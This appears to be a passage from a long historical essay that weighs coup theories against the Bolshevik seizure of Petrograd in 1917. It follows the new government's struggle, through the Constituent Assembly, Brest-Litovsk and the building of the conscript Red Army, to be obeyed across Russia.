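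This is a strong reply to Malaparte, but it weakens Trotsky's claim that the Bolsheviks had overwhelming majority support. At least in the barracks, his witnesses describe majority support for the Soviet, not specifically for the Bolsheviks. Trotsky remarks that the attacking side nearly always wants to seem to be defending itself, and many soldiers who had promised to protect the Congress of Soviets had not agreed to overthrow the government before the Congress met.

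### July and August in the same city

Two earlier crises in Petrograd help test these explanations. They involved much the same garrison and government, and neither brought the government down.

The July Days began on 3 July (16 July), when soldiers of the First Machine Gun Regiment came out against the government and called on factories and other regiments to join them. The next day hundreds of thousands of people were in the streets, including thousands of armed sailors from Kronstadt. A huge crowd surrounded the Tauride Palace, where the Menshevik and Socialist Revolutionary leaders of the soviets were meeting, and demanded that they take power. The leaders refused. The Bolsheviks first tried to restrain the movement and then put themselves at its head, but they never ordered anyone to arrest the ministers or take over the government's buildings.

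Much of the garrison had stayed neutral. On the night of 4 July (17 July), officials showed delegates from several regiments material that supposedly proved Lenin was a German agent, and word spread that loyal troops were coming from the front. Some of the neutral regiments then marched to the Tauride Palace to protect the leaders of the soviets. The movement collapsed within hours. The fighting had killed or wounded several hundred people. The government arrested Trotsky and other Bolsheviks, and Lenin went into hiding.

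The July crowd was perhaps ten times as large as the force that acted in October, yet it achieved much less. One possible explanation comes from Capozza's model, in which arms, command and closeness to the centre of power decide a coup, and extra people add nothing by themselves. The crowd had plenty of arms and was already at the palace door, but it lacked command, since nobody with authority over it had decided to take power. July is an imperfect test of the model, however, because most of the crowd wanted the Soviet to take power and had no plan to take it themselves.

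The neutral regiments' behavior that night fits Singh's theory well, because they moved once they heard that other troops were coming. But they had also just been told that Lenin was a traitor, which would have turned many soldiers against him whatever they thought of his chances. The two pieces of news arrived too close together to tell which mattered more. Either way, a few regiments changed the outcome by leaving their barracks, much as three units do in the example.

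Trotsky later judged that the Bolsheviks could have seized power in Petrograd at the beginning of July but could not have held it. He thought they could hope to do both from the middle of September, probably until about December. This judgement is convenient for him because it excuses the party's hesitation in July. It is still believable that the Bolsheviks could have seized power then, because the government had few defenders on 4 July and the crowd could probably have arrested the ministers. It is hard to prove that they could not have held it, but they would have faced hostile leaders in the soviets and probably much of the army at the front. The buildings were no better defended in October than they would have been in July, but by October the party had won a majority in the Petrograd Soviet. That majority gave it a claim on the soldiers' obedience that it could use after the ministers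 had gone.

The events of July may also help explain why so few people acted in October. According to Trotsky, workers and soldiers wanted a revolution more than before, but they had failed once and feared failing again. Some of the inaction in October may therefore have been caution, which the votes at the barracks would not have shown.

The August crisis came from the right. Kornilov, by then the army's commander-in-chief, had been negotiating with Kerensky about restoring discipline and bringing reliable troops to the capital. After confused exchanges through a go-between, Kerensky concluded that Kornilov was demanding dictatorial powers and dismissed him on 27 August (9 September). Kornilov refused to step down, and his cavalry continued towards Petrograd. Historians disagree about whether he had been plotting against Kerensky or had believed until his dismissal that they were working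 together.

Kornilov had rank and troops, but they were not enough to take Petrograd. Railway workers blocked the line and sent some of his trains the wrong way, and telegraph workers interfered with his messages. While the troops were stranded, agitators from the soviets and the local garrisons went among them and explained that there was no Bolshevik rising in Petrograd to put down. The soldiers refused to go any further, and there was hardly any fighting. Officers in the capital were supposed to support the march by rising themselves, but when the time came, Trotsky writes, "they had to be hunted up in the night clubs". The general leading the advance went to see Kerensky and then shot himself, and the government arrested Kornilov.

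Kornilov's failure suggests that rank helps a plotter only while soldiers expect one another to obey it. Since Order No. 1, Russian soldiers had grown used to checking their officers' orders with a committee, and Kornilov's men had time to do so while they were stuck for a few days on a blocked railway. Kornilov also had to move his force to the capital on a railway that other people ran, whereas the Military Revolutionary Committee's men were already there in October.

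Malaparte could fairly answer that neither case tests his technique, because the July crowd had no trained squads and Kornilov sent cavalry instead of technicians. The two failures show that neither great numbers nor a general's rank was enough. But they do count against his claim that the technique would have worked on any government. In July a few regiments came out for the government and ended a movement of hundreds of thousands overnight. A squad in a telephone exchange would have been much easier to remove, if the government had had regiments willing to do it.

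### Coup or revolution

Historians have argued over much the same question in different terms. In *The Russian Revolution* (1990), the American historian Richard Pipes calls the fall of the tsar a genuine revolution but October a classic coup, in which a small group of conspirators took power behind a show of mass participation. Rabinowitch, whose study of the garrison supplied much of the previous section, thinks the Bolsheviks won largely because their promises of peace, land and soviet government were popular in the capital's factories and barracks. He also describes the party as fairly open and divided, with local organisers who reported what workers and soldiers would accept and leaders who changed their plans accordingly.

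Both views are consistent with only a small number of people acting on 25 October. They differ over why most soldiers stayed in barracks. If Pipes is right, most of them were indifferent, and the number who acted is roughly the number needed to seize the capital. A small, disciplined group could then succeed against any government whose soldiers no longer cared what happened to it. If Rabinowitch is right, that number understates the support the committee needed, because a small force was enough only once most of the garrison had taken its side. A group without that support would have needed far more people or would have failed.

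According to the reports from October, nobody was eager to go into the streets, which supports Pipes, but everyone would answer the Soviet's call, which supports Rabinowitch. The committee never called out the whole garrison, so nobody found out whether it would have come. The soldiers' refusal to defend the government was tested on 24 and 25 October, when Kerensky needed troops and could not get them. The regiments had been saying for days that they would not obey the government. Rabinowitch therefore has the better explanation of why it fell so easily.

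Pipes has a stronger case about the government that followed. The garrison's soldiers had promised to obey the Soviet, but they had never voted for an all-Bolshevik cabinet. A small group of party leaders largely made that decision.

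## From holding the capital to being obeyed in the country

On the morning of 26 October the Bolsheviks held Petrograd's main buildings and had locked most of the old ministers in the Peter and Paul Fortress. Holding power in the rest of Russia had three parts. *Recognition* means that people accept a body as the government, whether or not they like it. *Obedience* means that officials and soldiers carry out its orders. *Control of territory* means that no rival can govern there. A government can have one without the others. In October, most people still recognised Kerensky's cabinet, long after the garrison had stopped obeying it.

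Lenin's cabinet started with very little of any of them. Victor Serge, a revolutionary who joined the Bolsheviks in 1919 and wrote a history of their first year in power, describes army headquarters and city and provincial councils sending the Smolny telegrams that denounced the "usurpers". The central telegraph agency refused to send the new government's dispatches. Red Guards had occupied the telegraph news agency on the 24th, so they apparently held the building without the staff's cooperation.

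### Kerensky's Cossacks and the officer cadets

Kerensky reached Pskov, the headquarters of the Northern Front, at about nine in the evening on 25 October. The front's commander, General Vladimir Cheremisov, had already cancelled the orders to send troops to the capital and said that the army should stay out of politics. Kerensky found one willing general, Pyotr Krasnov, whose cavalry corps had taken part in Kornilov's march. Krasnov was a monarchist who did not much like Kerensky, but he believed Kerensky's assurance that most of the army would support them. The corps was scattered, so Krasnov set off with about 700 men, most of them Cossack cavalry, and a dozen guns.

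They took Gatchina, south of the capital, on 27 October (9 November) without a fight, and Tsarskoye Selo the next day. The garrison of 16,000 at Tsarskoye Selo outnumbered Krasnov's men by more than twenty to one but declared itself neutral. Its neutrality let a few hundred Cossacks come within about 25 kilometres of Petrograd, just as neutral soldiers had let the Bolsheviks take the city.

Officer cadets in the city were meant to rise as Krasnov arrived. The organisers were mainly Mensheviks and Socialist Revolutionaries who had walked out of the Congress of Soviets. A Red Guard patrol caught one of the organisers carrying the plan, so the cadets rose early, on 29 October. About 830 cadets, under Polkovnikov, the former commander of the military district, captured some armoured cars, took the telephone exchange and cut off the Smolny's electricity. At 8.30 a.m. they telegraphed the whole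 city that they had won, and ordered the garrison to arrest the Military Revolutionary Committee's commissars. No regiment joined them. The committee's forces retook the exchange by 11 a.m. By 5 p.m., after shelling another military school, they had disarmed the last cadets at the rising's headquarters.

The cadets' rising is a better test of Malaparte's theory than the July Days or Kornilov's march. A small group of trained men, based at a school for military engineers, seized the technical centre of the city and announced victory before they had won it. The committee had done much the same four days earlier. The obvious difference is that the regiments had agreed in advance to ignore orders without the committee's signature, and Polkovnikov's orders lacked it. The test isn't perfect, because the courier's arrest spoiled the timing, and a rising that coincided with Krasnov's attack might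 have lasted longer.

Krasnov attacked on 30 October (12 November) at the Pulkovo Heights, just south of Petrograd. General accounts put about 5,000 men on the Soviet side. The Russian site bibliotekar.ru gives 8,000 Red Guards and sailors, supported by naval guns, but also adds some 800 cadets and shock troops to Krasnov's Cossacks. By either count, the defenders outnumbered the attackers by roughly six or seven to one. The Cossacks fell back, and some began to bargain with the Bolsheviks for a way home. On 1 November (14 November) Kerensky fled disguised as a sailor because he feared that his own men would hand him over. The Bolsheviks released Krasnov after he promised not to fight them, and he went to the Don, where he soon led an anti-Bolshevik Cossack government.

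This settled who would rule Petrograd. It also showed how few soldiers the new government could count on. Its existence was threatened and it had a garrison of about 150,000 nearby, but it got only 5,000 to 8,000 people to the battlefield, many of them factory workers and sailors.

### A week of fighting in Moscow

1914-1918-Online's *Russian civil war* contrasts the quick coup in Petrograd with the violent and indecisive street fighting in Moscow, which some historians consider the start of the civil war. The Bolsheviks had looked, if anything, stronger in Moscow, where they had won just over half the seats in the district councils in September and the garrison had voted overwhelmingly for them. But Moscow had separate soviets for workers and soldiers, and the Socialist Revolutionaries still had a strong following among the soldiers' deputies. The city's Bolshevik leaders were also more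 cautious than those in Petrograd.

Moscow's Military Revolutionary Committee put troops into the Kremlin on the night of 26 October. The arsenal issued 1,500 rifles for the workers, but cadets blocked the gates and kept the rifles inside. Konstantin Ryabtsev, who commanded the district for the old government, negotiated while he waited for help from the front. On the 27th about 300 officers, cadets and students gathered at a military school to fight the Bolsheviks, and they or their allies soon held the post office, the telegraph and the telephone exchange.

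The next morning Ryabtsev told Berzin, the Bolshevik in charge of the Kremlin, that the whole city was in government hands. This was false, but Berzin had lost contact with his committee and could not check, so he surrendered. The cadets then fired on soldiers of the 56th Regiment in the Kremlin yard. Accounts disagree on whether someone had shot at the cadets first, and estimates of the dead range from 50 to 300.

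Up to this point Ryabtsev's side had followed the method Singh describes for successful coups, controlling communications and persuading an isolated opponent that the contest was over. But the committee and the trade unions called a general strike, and delegates from across the garrison offered their units and decided to hold new elections to the soldiers' soviet. By the evening of the 28th the committee's forces surrounded the centre. Several thousand more men came from outside the city, and Ryabtsev's side gave up on 2 November (15 November).

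The Bolshevik side buried 238 of its dead after the fighting in Moscow, about five times Kulegin's total for Petrograd, and that figure excludes the cadets and bystanders who died. Part of the reason may be that in Petrograd a single soviet had spent two weeks collecting the regiments' promises before anyone took a building, while the Moscow garrison's delegates made theirs after the shooting had begun. Differences in leadership probably mattered too, as did luck.

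### The railway union's ultimatum

The railways were the first large organisation that the Bolsheviks could not simply occupy. The railway union's executive committee, known as Vikzhel, had about 40 members. Left Socialist Revolutionaries were the largest group but held only about a quarter of the seats. During the October crisis the committee took control of the network. It blocked troop trains for both sides and threatened to stop all traffic from midnight on 29 October unless the socialist parties agreed to negotiate a joint government.

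Petrograd had only enough grain for a day or two when the Provisional Government fell, so a strike could have starved the city within a week. This made the threat frightening but also hard to carry out. *Strike of State Employees* (1917), a report in the Socialist Revolutionaries' newspaper Delo Naroda, mentions that the union's leaders had considered striking against the Bolsheviks but dropped the idea because it would affect the food supply. The ultimatum may therefore have been partly a bluff.

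Twenty-six delegates from the socialist parties met on the night of the 29th, while Krasnov was still advancing and the Bolsheviks were losing in Moscow. The Bolshevik Central Committee, meeting without Lenin and Trotsky, had agreed to the talks, and Kamenev was willing to discuss a cabinet that excluded both men and had no Bolshevik majority. The other parties saw that the Bolsheviks were weak and asked for more. They wanted the Red Guards disarmed and the garrison placed under the city council, although they had no force to back these demands. Within days Krasnov and the Moscow cadets had lost, and Lenin set terms that the other parties could not accept. Kamenev and several other moderate Bolsheviks resigned their posts in protest.

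The railwaymen's union did not get its coalition of all the socialist parties. Some weeks later, partly because of pressure from the railwaymen, the Left Socialist Revolutionaries joined the cabinet, which gave Lenin an ally with a following among peasants. If Kerensky had found a few thousand willing soldiers, Lenin might easily have lost office in the talks, less than two weeks after taking it.

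### The civil servants and the State Bank

The old government's supporters had prepared for a Bolshevik seizure of power. On 20 October (2 November) the interior minister, the Menshevik Aleksei Nikitin, had said that even if the Bolsheviks captured power, "we shall refuse to cooperate with them", and they would be isolated. Civil servants largely did refuse. The newspaper Delo Naroda reported that the staff of the Foreign Ministry laughed when Trotsky introduced himself as their new minister, and went home when he told them to go back to work. Employees of the ministries of agriculture, education, food and finance passed resolutions refusing to serve the new commissars. Delo Naroda was hostile to the Bolsheviks and had reason to make the strike sound complete, but Bolshevik accounts also describe empty offices, missing funds and clerks who hid the books.

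The fullest of these concerns the State Bank. The committee's forces already held the building when Lenin's cabinet asked the bank for ten million roubles. *How We Got Control of the State Bank* (Obolenskii-Osinskii, 1918), by the commissar who eventually ran the bank, explains why the cabinet did not get the money. The manager, Ivan Shipov, replied that the rules allowed him to pay the government only on an order from the Treasury. The commissar for finance tried force and marched a detachment of sailors and soldiers to the door, accompanied by a band. The bank's guards and junior employees, who had been friendly until then, feared looting and protested, and the detachment had to leave.

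The government dismissed Shipov and drew up a decree to get round the rules. Two of his assistants had recommended this plan, but when the commissars brought them the decree in mid-November, they refused to carry it out. The next morning nearly all the officials were on strike. The new managers included a specialist in the theory of banking, but nobody who knew how this bank worked, and Obolenskii-Osinskii compares walking its corridors to entering a "virgin forest". They did not know how many vaults there were or who had the keys. They borrowed bookkeepers from workers' organisations and insurance boards. They also had sailors bring in the officials who held the keys, and threatened those officials with arrest until they handed the keys over.

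That evening someone emptied the keys onto a table in front of Lenin, who said he wanted money. Getting it took another three days, because the accountants who had stayed at work regarded the bank as a public service, like the water supply, and might have walked out if the commissars had simply taken it. The first five million roubles left the building in sacks, under armed guard. If the account uses the modern calendar, as seems likely, this was more than three weeks after the Bolsheviks took the bank.

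Obolenskii-Osinskii wrote for a Soviet newspaper on the first anniversary of the revolution and told the story as a triumph. That makes the embarrassing parts more credible, since he had no need to invent them. These parts show that the state machinery largely stopped when the Bolsheviks took it, which complicates one LessWrong commenter's claim that they took it over in a "decapitation strike". They had to restart it office by office, using junior staff, borrowed clerks and threats to the pensions of dismissed officials. The civil servants' strike faded over the winter. In December the government founded a political police, the Cheka, whose tasks included fighting what it called sabotage. The strike delayed the new government by weeks but did not bring it down, perhaps because people who live on salaries can't strike for very long.

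### Army headquarters and the soldiers

The army's general headquarters in Mogilev, about 600 kilometres south of Petrograd, still nominally commanded several million men. General Nikolai Dukhonin, the acting commander-in-chief, refused Lenin's order to open armistice talks with the Germans. Lenin dismissed him by telegraph and appointed Nikolai Krylenko, a Bolshevik who held the army's lowest officer rank. Krylenko travelled to Mogilev with a force of soldiers and sailors and occupied the headquarters on 20 November (3 December), almost without resistance. A crowd of Krylenko's men killed Dukhonin at the railway station.

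By then soldiers had been changing sides for weeks, voting out the Mensheviks and Socialist Revolutionaries who ran many of their committees. On 27 October, for example, delegates of the 1st Grenadier Division demanded that their army's committee give way to the Bolsheviks, threatened to use armed force if it did not, and promised to obey only orders that the Bolshevik group approved. As in Petrograd, Krylenko could take over the high command with a small force because the units beneath it had already stopped obeying the generals.

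The Bolsheviks' gains at Mogilev are less clear. They removed a rival centre of command, which mattered a good deal because another general might have used it to organise a march on the capital. But they did not acquire an army, because most soldiers supported the new government for its promise to end the war and took that promise as permission to go home.

### The march through the towns

Mawdsley (2014), in *International Responses to the Russian Civil War (Russian Empire)*, writes that the Bolsheviks at first controlled only a few urban centres, with a power vacuum in the vast rural interior. The Cossack territories of the south and east rejected the new government, as did regions with their own national movements, above all Ukraine. Groups of revolutionary soldiers and Red Guards then travelled out from the industrial towns by rail and generally met little effective resistance. In January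 1918 Red Guards drove the Volunteer Army, a small force that former tsarist generals were assembling, out of the Don Cossack territory. By February no major centre openly opposed Petrograd. Lenin called these months a "triumphal march", and Mawdsley thinks the phrase apt but adds that control was still tenuous.

About 10,000 Soviet troops arrived in Kharkiv, an industrial city in eastern Ukraine, in December. They faced 2,700 Ukrainian soldiers and had disarmed the last Ukrainian regiments by 28 December (10 January). The troops were so violent that the local Bolsheviks joined the city council in asking them to leave. In Tashkent, in Central Asia, a coalition of left-wing parties won power on 31 October (13 November) after four days of fighting. The coalition had come into open conflict with the Provisional Government's officials in September, so the seizure of Petrograd in October can't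 have started that conflict.

The march missed some places. In Yakutsk, in eastern Siberia, the radical left was weak, and a regional council refused to accept the Bolsheviks and governed until a Red detachment arrived in July 1918. *Break-up of the Russian Empire* describes a larger failure in Transcaucasia, south of the Caucasus mountains, where every socialist party except the Bolsheviks backed a declaration of independence. The region later split into Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan. In both cases, the people who rejected Petrograd already had organisations that could govern, and the Bolsheviks had no large force nearby.

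### The Constituent Assembly

During this expansion, Russians voted for the Constituent Assembly, which was supposed to give the country a permanent government. The Bolsheviks had criticized Kerensky for delaying the election and now let it go ahead, beginning on 12 November (25 November). Nearly 46 million people voted, a turnout of about 64 per cent.

| Party | Votes | Share of votes | Seats (of 767) |
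|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist Revolutionaries | 17.3 million | 37.6% | 324 |
| Bolsheviks | 10.7 million | 23.3% | 183 |
| Ukrainian Socialist Revolutionaries | 5.8 million | 12.7% | 110 |
| Constitutional Democrats (liberals) | 2.1 million | 4.6% | 16 |
| Mensheviks | 1.4 million | 3.0% | 18 |
| Cossack lists | 0.9 million | 2.0% | 17 |

Smaller parties, many of them national ones, won the remaining seats. Counts vary a little because returns from some districts are missing or incomplete, but the Bolsheviks fall short of a majority in all of them. The Russian and Ukrainian Socialist Revolutionaries together had 434 seats, well over half. The Bolsheviks objected that the Socialist Revolutionaries had drawn up their lists before the party split, so peasants who supported its left wing could not vote for it separately. The complaint was fair, but 23 per cent still did not give the Bolsheviks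 a mandate to govern alone.

The Assembly met in the Tauride Palace on 5 January 1918 (18 January in the Gregorian calendar) and elected the Socialist Revolutionary Viktor Chernov as chairman. Earlier that day, soldiers and Red Guards had fired on a march supporting the Assembly and killed several people. The deputies declared Russia a democratic federal republic during a session that ran through the night until the commander of the guard told them to go home. When they came back the next day, they found the doors locked, and no regiment in the city came out to defend them.

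The Assembly had a far better claim to recognition than Lenin's cabinet, but its support was concentrated far from the capital. The Socialist Revolutionaries won 87 per cent of the vote in the Altai region of Siberia, but only 27 per cent among the sailors of the Baltic Fleet, who were armed and stationed near the capital. Like Kerensky, the Assembly depended on nearby soldiers for protection, and the cabinet had more control over them.

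The Bolsheviks closed the Assembly easily, but doing so stirred up opposition. *Introduction* (Retish, Novikova and Badcock, 2015), the opening chapter of a collection on the revolution in the provinces, names the closure and the peace treaty that followed as the events that galvanised the Bolsheviks' opponents. The opponents now included many socialists and liberals as well as tsarist officers. In June 1918 a group of former deputies set up a rival government in Samara, on the Volga, and claimed to rule in the Assembly's name.

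### Brest-Litovsk

Germany and its allies agreed to an armistice in December and then presented their terms at Brest-Litovsk, a fortress town behind the German lines. According to Mawdsley, the terms required Russia to demobilise its army, stop revolutionary agitation and give up Poland, Finland, the Baltic lands, Belarus and Ukraine. The Bolsheviks hoped that revolution in Germany would make an answer unnecessary, and Trotsky broke off the talks. On 18 February 1918 the German army advanced along the whole front.

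The Bolsheviks could do very little to stop it. The soldiers who had refused to fight for Kerensky also refused to fight for Lenin, and many had already left. Their inaction had been enough to let the Bolsheviks take Petrograd in October, but resisting an invasion required soldiers who would risk their lives on orders. Lenin told his colleagues that the government needed a "breathing space" and made them accept terms that most had wanted to reject. They signed on 3 March and moved the capital to Moscow, further from the German lines.

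The treaty is usually said to have taken about a third of the old empire's population, roughly half of its industry and nearly nine-tenths of its coal mines. These figures overstate what Lenin gave up because they use the Russia of 1914 as the baseline. The Germans had occupied Poland and part of the Baltic lands since 1915, and Finland had declared independence in December 1917. Ukraine was the largest real loss, because Soviet troops had only just taken its main cities and it had much of the grain and coal that the north needed.

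Of the three parts of holding power, Lenin gave up territory to keep the obedience he had. An order to fight on would probably have shown how few soldiers would follow it, and a German march on Petrograd could have ended the government. In return, he received a form of recognition from Germany. Mawdsley writes that the conservative generals and politicians in Berlin preferred a weak and pliable Bolshevik government to the alternatives, at least for the moment. The government survived the spring of 1918 partly because an enemy that could have removed it found it useful. The Left Socialist Revolutionaries left the cabinet in protest at the treaty.

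### Who was following whom

The speed of the triumphal march is the best evidence from this period that seizing power is easy. Within four months of taking Petrograd, using detachments that seldom exceeded a few thousand men, the Bolsheviks had no open rival in any major centre of the largest country in the world. On this reading, a small force could gain most of the country by taking the capital, because most of the provinces accepted whoever held it.

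Historians of the provinces tend to interpret the same months differently. Retish and colleagues see the Bolshevik advance in many provincial centres as the final collapse of central authority and a drive for local autonomy. Rosenberg's *Russian Labour and Bolshevik Power after October* describes the party as part of a vast social upheaval over which it had very little control. If they are right, towns that declared for soviet power in November were often taking power for themselves, and Petrograd's only contribution was to stop preventing them.

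The government's own documents partly support them. At the turn of the year the People's Commissariat of the Interior, in *Organization of Local Self Government* (1918), described soviet rule in the localities as merely confirming that power had already changed hands. Lenin's cabinet, the Soviet of People's Commissars, called local soviets "quite independent" in local matters in its instructions, *Rights and Duties of Local Soviets* (1918), but required them to follow central decrees and report what they did. Some soviets took their independence more seriously than these obligations. Penter and Sablin (2020), in *Soviet federalism from below*, examine the self-proclaimed soviet republics in Odessa and the Russian Far East. They point out that the Third Congress of Soviets, in January 1918, seemed to legitimise such republics by declaring Russia a federation of soviets as well as of nations.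 The Far Eastern government, under the Bolshevik Aleksandr Krasnoshchekov, disobeyed both the Siberian soviets' executive and the central government.

Orders that people dislike test obedience better than orders they welcome, and the new government had issued few unwelcome ones. The Decree on Land gave peasants the estates they were already seizing, and the Decree on Peace promised soldiers an end to the war they had stopped fighting. Villages and regiments that followed these decrees were doing what they already wanted to do. When the government needed something people were unwilling to give, such as a bank clerk's cooperation or a stand against the Germans, it had to use threats or go without.

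The provincial historians' argument has limits too. Local soviets did not capture Mogilev, and they would probably not have driven the Volunteer Army off the Don without outside help. The centre sent men by rail to places where organised opponents might have gathered, and these expeditions mattered out of proportion to their size. As the government, the Bolsheviks could also issue national decrees, spend the State Bank's money and negotiate with the Germans, which no local soviet could do. Holding the capital therefore helped them in the winter of 1917–18, but far less of Russia would do as Petrograd asked than the number of towns that declared soviet power suggests.

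In May 1918, a revolt showed that holding the capital had not given the Bolsheviks control of the country. The Czechoslovak Corps, a force of former prisoners of war and emigrants leaving Russia along the Trans-Siberian railway, mutinied, fearing that the Soviet authorities would disarm them. Local opponents of the Bolsheviks rose alongside them, and together they took the central Volga and the main railway across Siberia.

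## Fighting the civil war: from Red Guards to a conscript army

In mid-May 1918, the Czechoslovak Corps, usually known as the Czechoslovak Legion, had about 34,500 men, slightly more than Trotsky's estimate of how many people took part in the seizure of Petrograd. That total is the sum of the figures in Volkov's *Czechoslovak Legions (Russian Empire)* (2014): about 8,000 riflemen around Penza, west of the Volga; more than 8,000 around Chelyabinsk in the Urals; some 4,500 in central Siberia; and 14,000 at Vladivostok on the Pacific. HistoryNet gives 50,000 to 65,000, which probably covers everyone who joined over time, since Volkov counts more than 56,000 soldiers in the evacuation that ended in 1920.

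The legionaries wanted to leave Russia. They had fought in the Russian army against Austria-Hungary, hoping to win an independent state, and after Russia's armistice France agreed to take them over. To reach the Western Front they had to cross Siberia by rail and then sail round the world. On 14 May some of them fought with Hungarian prisoners of war at Chelyabinsk station, and a man died. Cambridge University Library's *The Czechoslovak Legion* recounts that Trotsky then ordered the Soviet authorities to disarm all the legionaries and kill any who resisted. Few towns along the railway had enough soldiers to carry out the order.

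By June the Legion had seized much of the railway between Penza and Krasnoyarsk, and by September it controlled the whole line, according to Omniatlas's *Northern Eurasia 1918*. Bullock's *The Czech Legion 1914–1920* puts its gains at 6,000 miles (nearly 10,000 kilometres) of territory along the railways.

This was another easy seizure, on a far larger scale than the one in Petrograd. The Legion's men were already at the stations when the fighting began, as the Military Revolutionary Committee's men had already been in the capital. They also faced little organised opposition, and Mawdsley notes that they had remained an effective army while Russian units had not. But the Legion relied on local Russians to govern the territory it had taken, and its soldiers did not want to stay. Czechoslovakia declared independence in October 1918, and that autumn, Volkov writes, some regiments refused orders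 to go to the front.

### From volunteers to conscripts

The Bolsheviks had almost no army to send against the Legion. Footman, in *The Red Army and the Civil War in the East*, blames the disintegration of the old army largely on them. In January 1918 they decreed a new army of volunteers. Nikolai Podvoisky, who had helped direct the attack on the Winter Palace and was now commissar for war, expected 300,000 Moscow workers to join in February. Orlando Figes (1990), in *The Red Army and Mass Mobilization during the Russian Civil War 1918-1920*, reports that about 20,000 joined in Moscow and only 6,000 in Petrograd, where the Red Guards had numbered more than 20,000 in October. The Germans beat the new force at Narva in February.

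Most Red Guards had to do little to take Petrograd. They acted in their own city for a night or two, against defenders who mostly left or surrendered, and then they could go home. The civil war required people to leave their families for months, obey strangers and stand their ground against trained troops. Many of the volunteers of 1918 would do none of this. Their brigades ranged from 25 to 1,200 men, who elected their commanders and often voted on plans of attack by a show of hands. Some brigades planned attacks with a school geography map. They typically drove the enemy out of their own district and then stopped fighting. Men in regions near the front were four times as likely to volunteer as men in regions further away.

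The Red Guards were only a small part of the new army. Of the 306,000 volunteers registered on 10 May 1918, 34,000, or about one in nine, had come from the Red Guards. A survey that autumn found that 70 per cent of volunteers had served in the tsar's army. Some preferred army life to hunger and unemployment. Others joined to get a gun and a uniform, then sold them and joined again somewhere else.

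At the end of May, after the Legion's revolt, the government turned to conscription. It worked fairly well in the cities. One call-up in Moscow brought in 9,000 of the 10,000 to 12,000 recruits expected. It failed in the countryside. The government called up 275,000 men, mostly peasants, in the districts nearest the fighting, but only 40,000 appeared in the first two months.

Soviet officials did not know who the missing men were. The army's register required up to 50 kinds of information about each person, and usually only the village commune had it. A village that did not want to send its men could refuse to set up a military committee or to help one. Even in 1919, only 28 per cent of rural townships in European Russia had such a committee. Figes therefore describes the early call-ups as "semi-voluntary". Some villages declared themselves "neutral republics" and raised their own brigades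 to keep both armies out.

Neutrality had helped the Bolsheviks in October, but now it hurt them, because a neutral village gave them no soldiers, horses or grain. In October they had needed about 120,000 soldiers to do nothing. Now they needed millions of people to risk their lives or give up property, which was the main reason the methods of October could not win the war.

The government solved part of the problem by building an administration. It completed its first full register at the beginning of 1919, and party members gradually took over the township soviets and military committees. It also learned which demands peasants thought fair. In April 1919 it asked each township for 10 to 20 men, regardless of size, but by mid-June only 13,633 of an expected 118,000 had turned up. Calling up every man born in a given year worked better, because peasants were used to it from the world war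 and it treated villages alike.

### Five million soldiers, and how many fought

In October 1918 Lenin demanded an army of three million by the spring, but in December his own Defence Council concluded that the economy could support only 1.5 million. The Red Army had about 800,000 men in January 1919, passed 1.5 million that spring, and had three million by January 1920. By late 1920 it had more than five million, about three-quarters of them peasants.

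Only a small minority of these men fought. The table uses Figes's figures.

| Date | Total strength | Active fighters | Fighters as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1919 | 1.8 million | 383,000 | 21% |
| 1 June 1920 | 4.59 million | 338,000 | 7% |
| 1 August 1920 | 4.88 million | 495,000 | 10% |
| October 1920 | Nearly 5.5 million | 700,000 at most | 13% at most |

In October 1920, 2.25 million Red Army men were still in training and had not joined a unit. Hundreds of thousands more were in reserve units or in "labour armies", which did civilian work. The army had 700,000 fighters, of whom no more than 500,000 had proper weapons. Each side rarely had more than 100,000 men on any one front.

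The totals are also too high. The army often recorded a returning deserter as a new soldier, so it counted some men two or three times. Units hid their losses because their rations depended on their numbers. Figes thinks the army's real strength came near five million only in the last three months of 1920.

The army grew so large partly because it lost men so quickly. Figes describes a vicious circle in which mass conscription caused shortages of food, boots and training, the shortages made men desert, and the army had to conscript more men to replace them. In some units 60 to 90 per cent of the men had no uniform. In May 1919 the army was firing 70 to 90 million rounds a month, while the main arsenal at Tula, south of Moscow, made 20 million.

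Between June 1919 and June 1920 the authorities registered 2.64 million deserters, almost as many people as the army gained over the same period. Figes estimates that 3.7 million deserted over the whole war, plus perhaps another million whom nobody registered. Most deserters had not run from battle, and front-line units accounted for only 5 to 7 per cent of desertions. The authorities classed about 90 per cent of the registered deserters as "weak-willed", meaning that they had been missing for less than two weeks, had a reasonable excuse or had reported late, sometimes because the call-up order had reached their village late. Many went home for the harvest, and 1.5 million of the registered deserters gave themselves up.

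The army had too many deserters to punish them all. In November 1918 Trotsky ordered that all deserters be shot on the spot, an order Figes regards as propaganda. In the last seven months of 1919 the authorities registered about 1.5 million deserters, and courts sentenced 612 of them to death, or roughly one in 2,500, not counting killings without trial. Near the front, troops took deserters' relatives hostage, fined villages, burned some, and shot village leaders. These measures mostly drove more people into the woods to join armed bands of deserters. Amnesties worked much better. During one amnesty week in June 1919, 98,000 deserters came back, and another 132,000 returned the next week.

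### Officers, commissars and hostages

The new army was also short of 55,000 officers in the early summer of 1918. Trotsky, who had replaced Podvoisky, banned the election of officers and recruited former tsarist officers. The military history site Weapons and Warfare puts their number at more than 8,000 within weeks and 30,000 by the end of 1918. The Bolsheviks called them "military specialists" to avoid the hated word "officer". Some volunteered, and the authorities forced others to serve.

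1914-1918-Online explains that a specialist's orders had to be countersigned by a commissar, a political supervisor whom the party trusted. In October, the Military Revolutionary Committee had used its signature to make the old army's officers powerless. Requiring a commissar's signature now let the Bolsheviks use those officers' skills without giving them sole control of the troops.

The Bolsheviks also threatened officers' families to deter defection. In September 1918 Trotsky ordered the army to list the officers who had deserted to the enemy, with details of their relatives, and to arrest the relatives. It is much less clear how often these arrests took place, but officers had reason to expect that their parents, wives or children might be arrested if they changed sides.

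These controls did not stop every betrayal. Nearly the whole faculty of the General Staff Academy went over to the enemy on the Volga in 1918. From August to November 1919, there were 60 reported cases of former tsarist officers deserting to the enemy, against 373 among the army's other officers. Figes takes this as evidence that the former tsarist officers were less likely to desert. He may be right, but he does not give the number of officers in each group, so the desertion rates can't be compared. The figures also can't separate the effect of threats from that of patriotism, regular rations or a belief that the Reds would win.

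As with the State Bank's clerks the previous winter, the Bolsheviks still needed the old state's employees, and they used supervision, threats and pay to get them to work.

### The crises of 1918 and 1919

Soviet territory was at its smallest in the summer of 1918. The Germans occupied the Baltic lands, Belarus and Ukraine, and protected a hostile Cossack government on the Don. The Volunteer Army was taking the Kuban, further south. The Legion and its Russian allies held the middle Volga, the Urals and Siberia, and Allied troops had landed in the northern ports. Lenin's government was left with northern and central European Russia, around Moscow and Petrograd.

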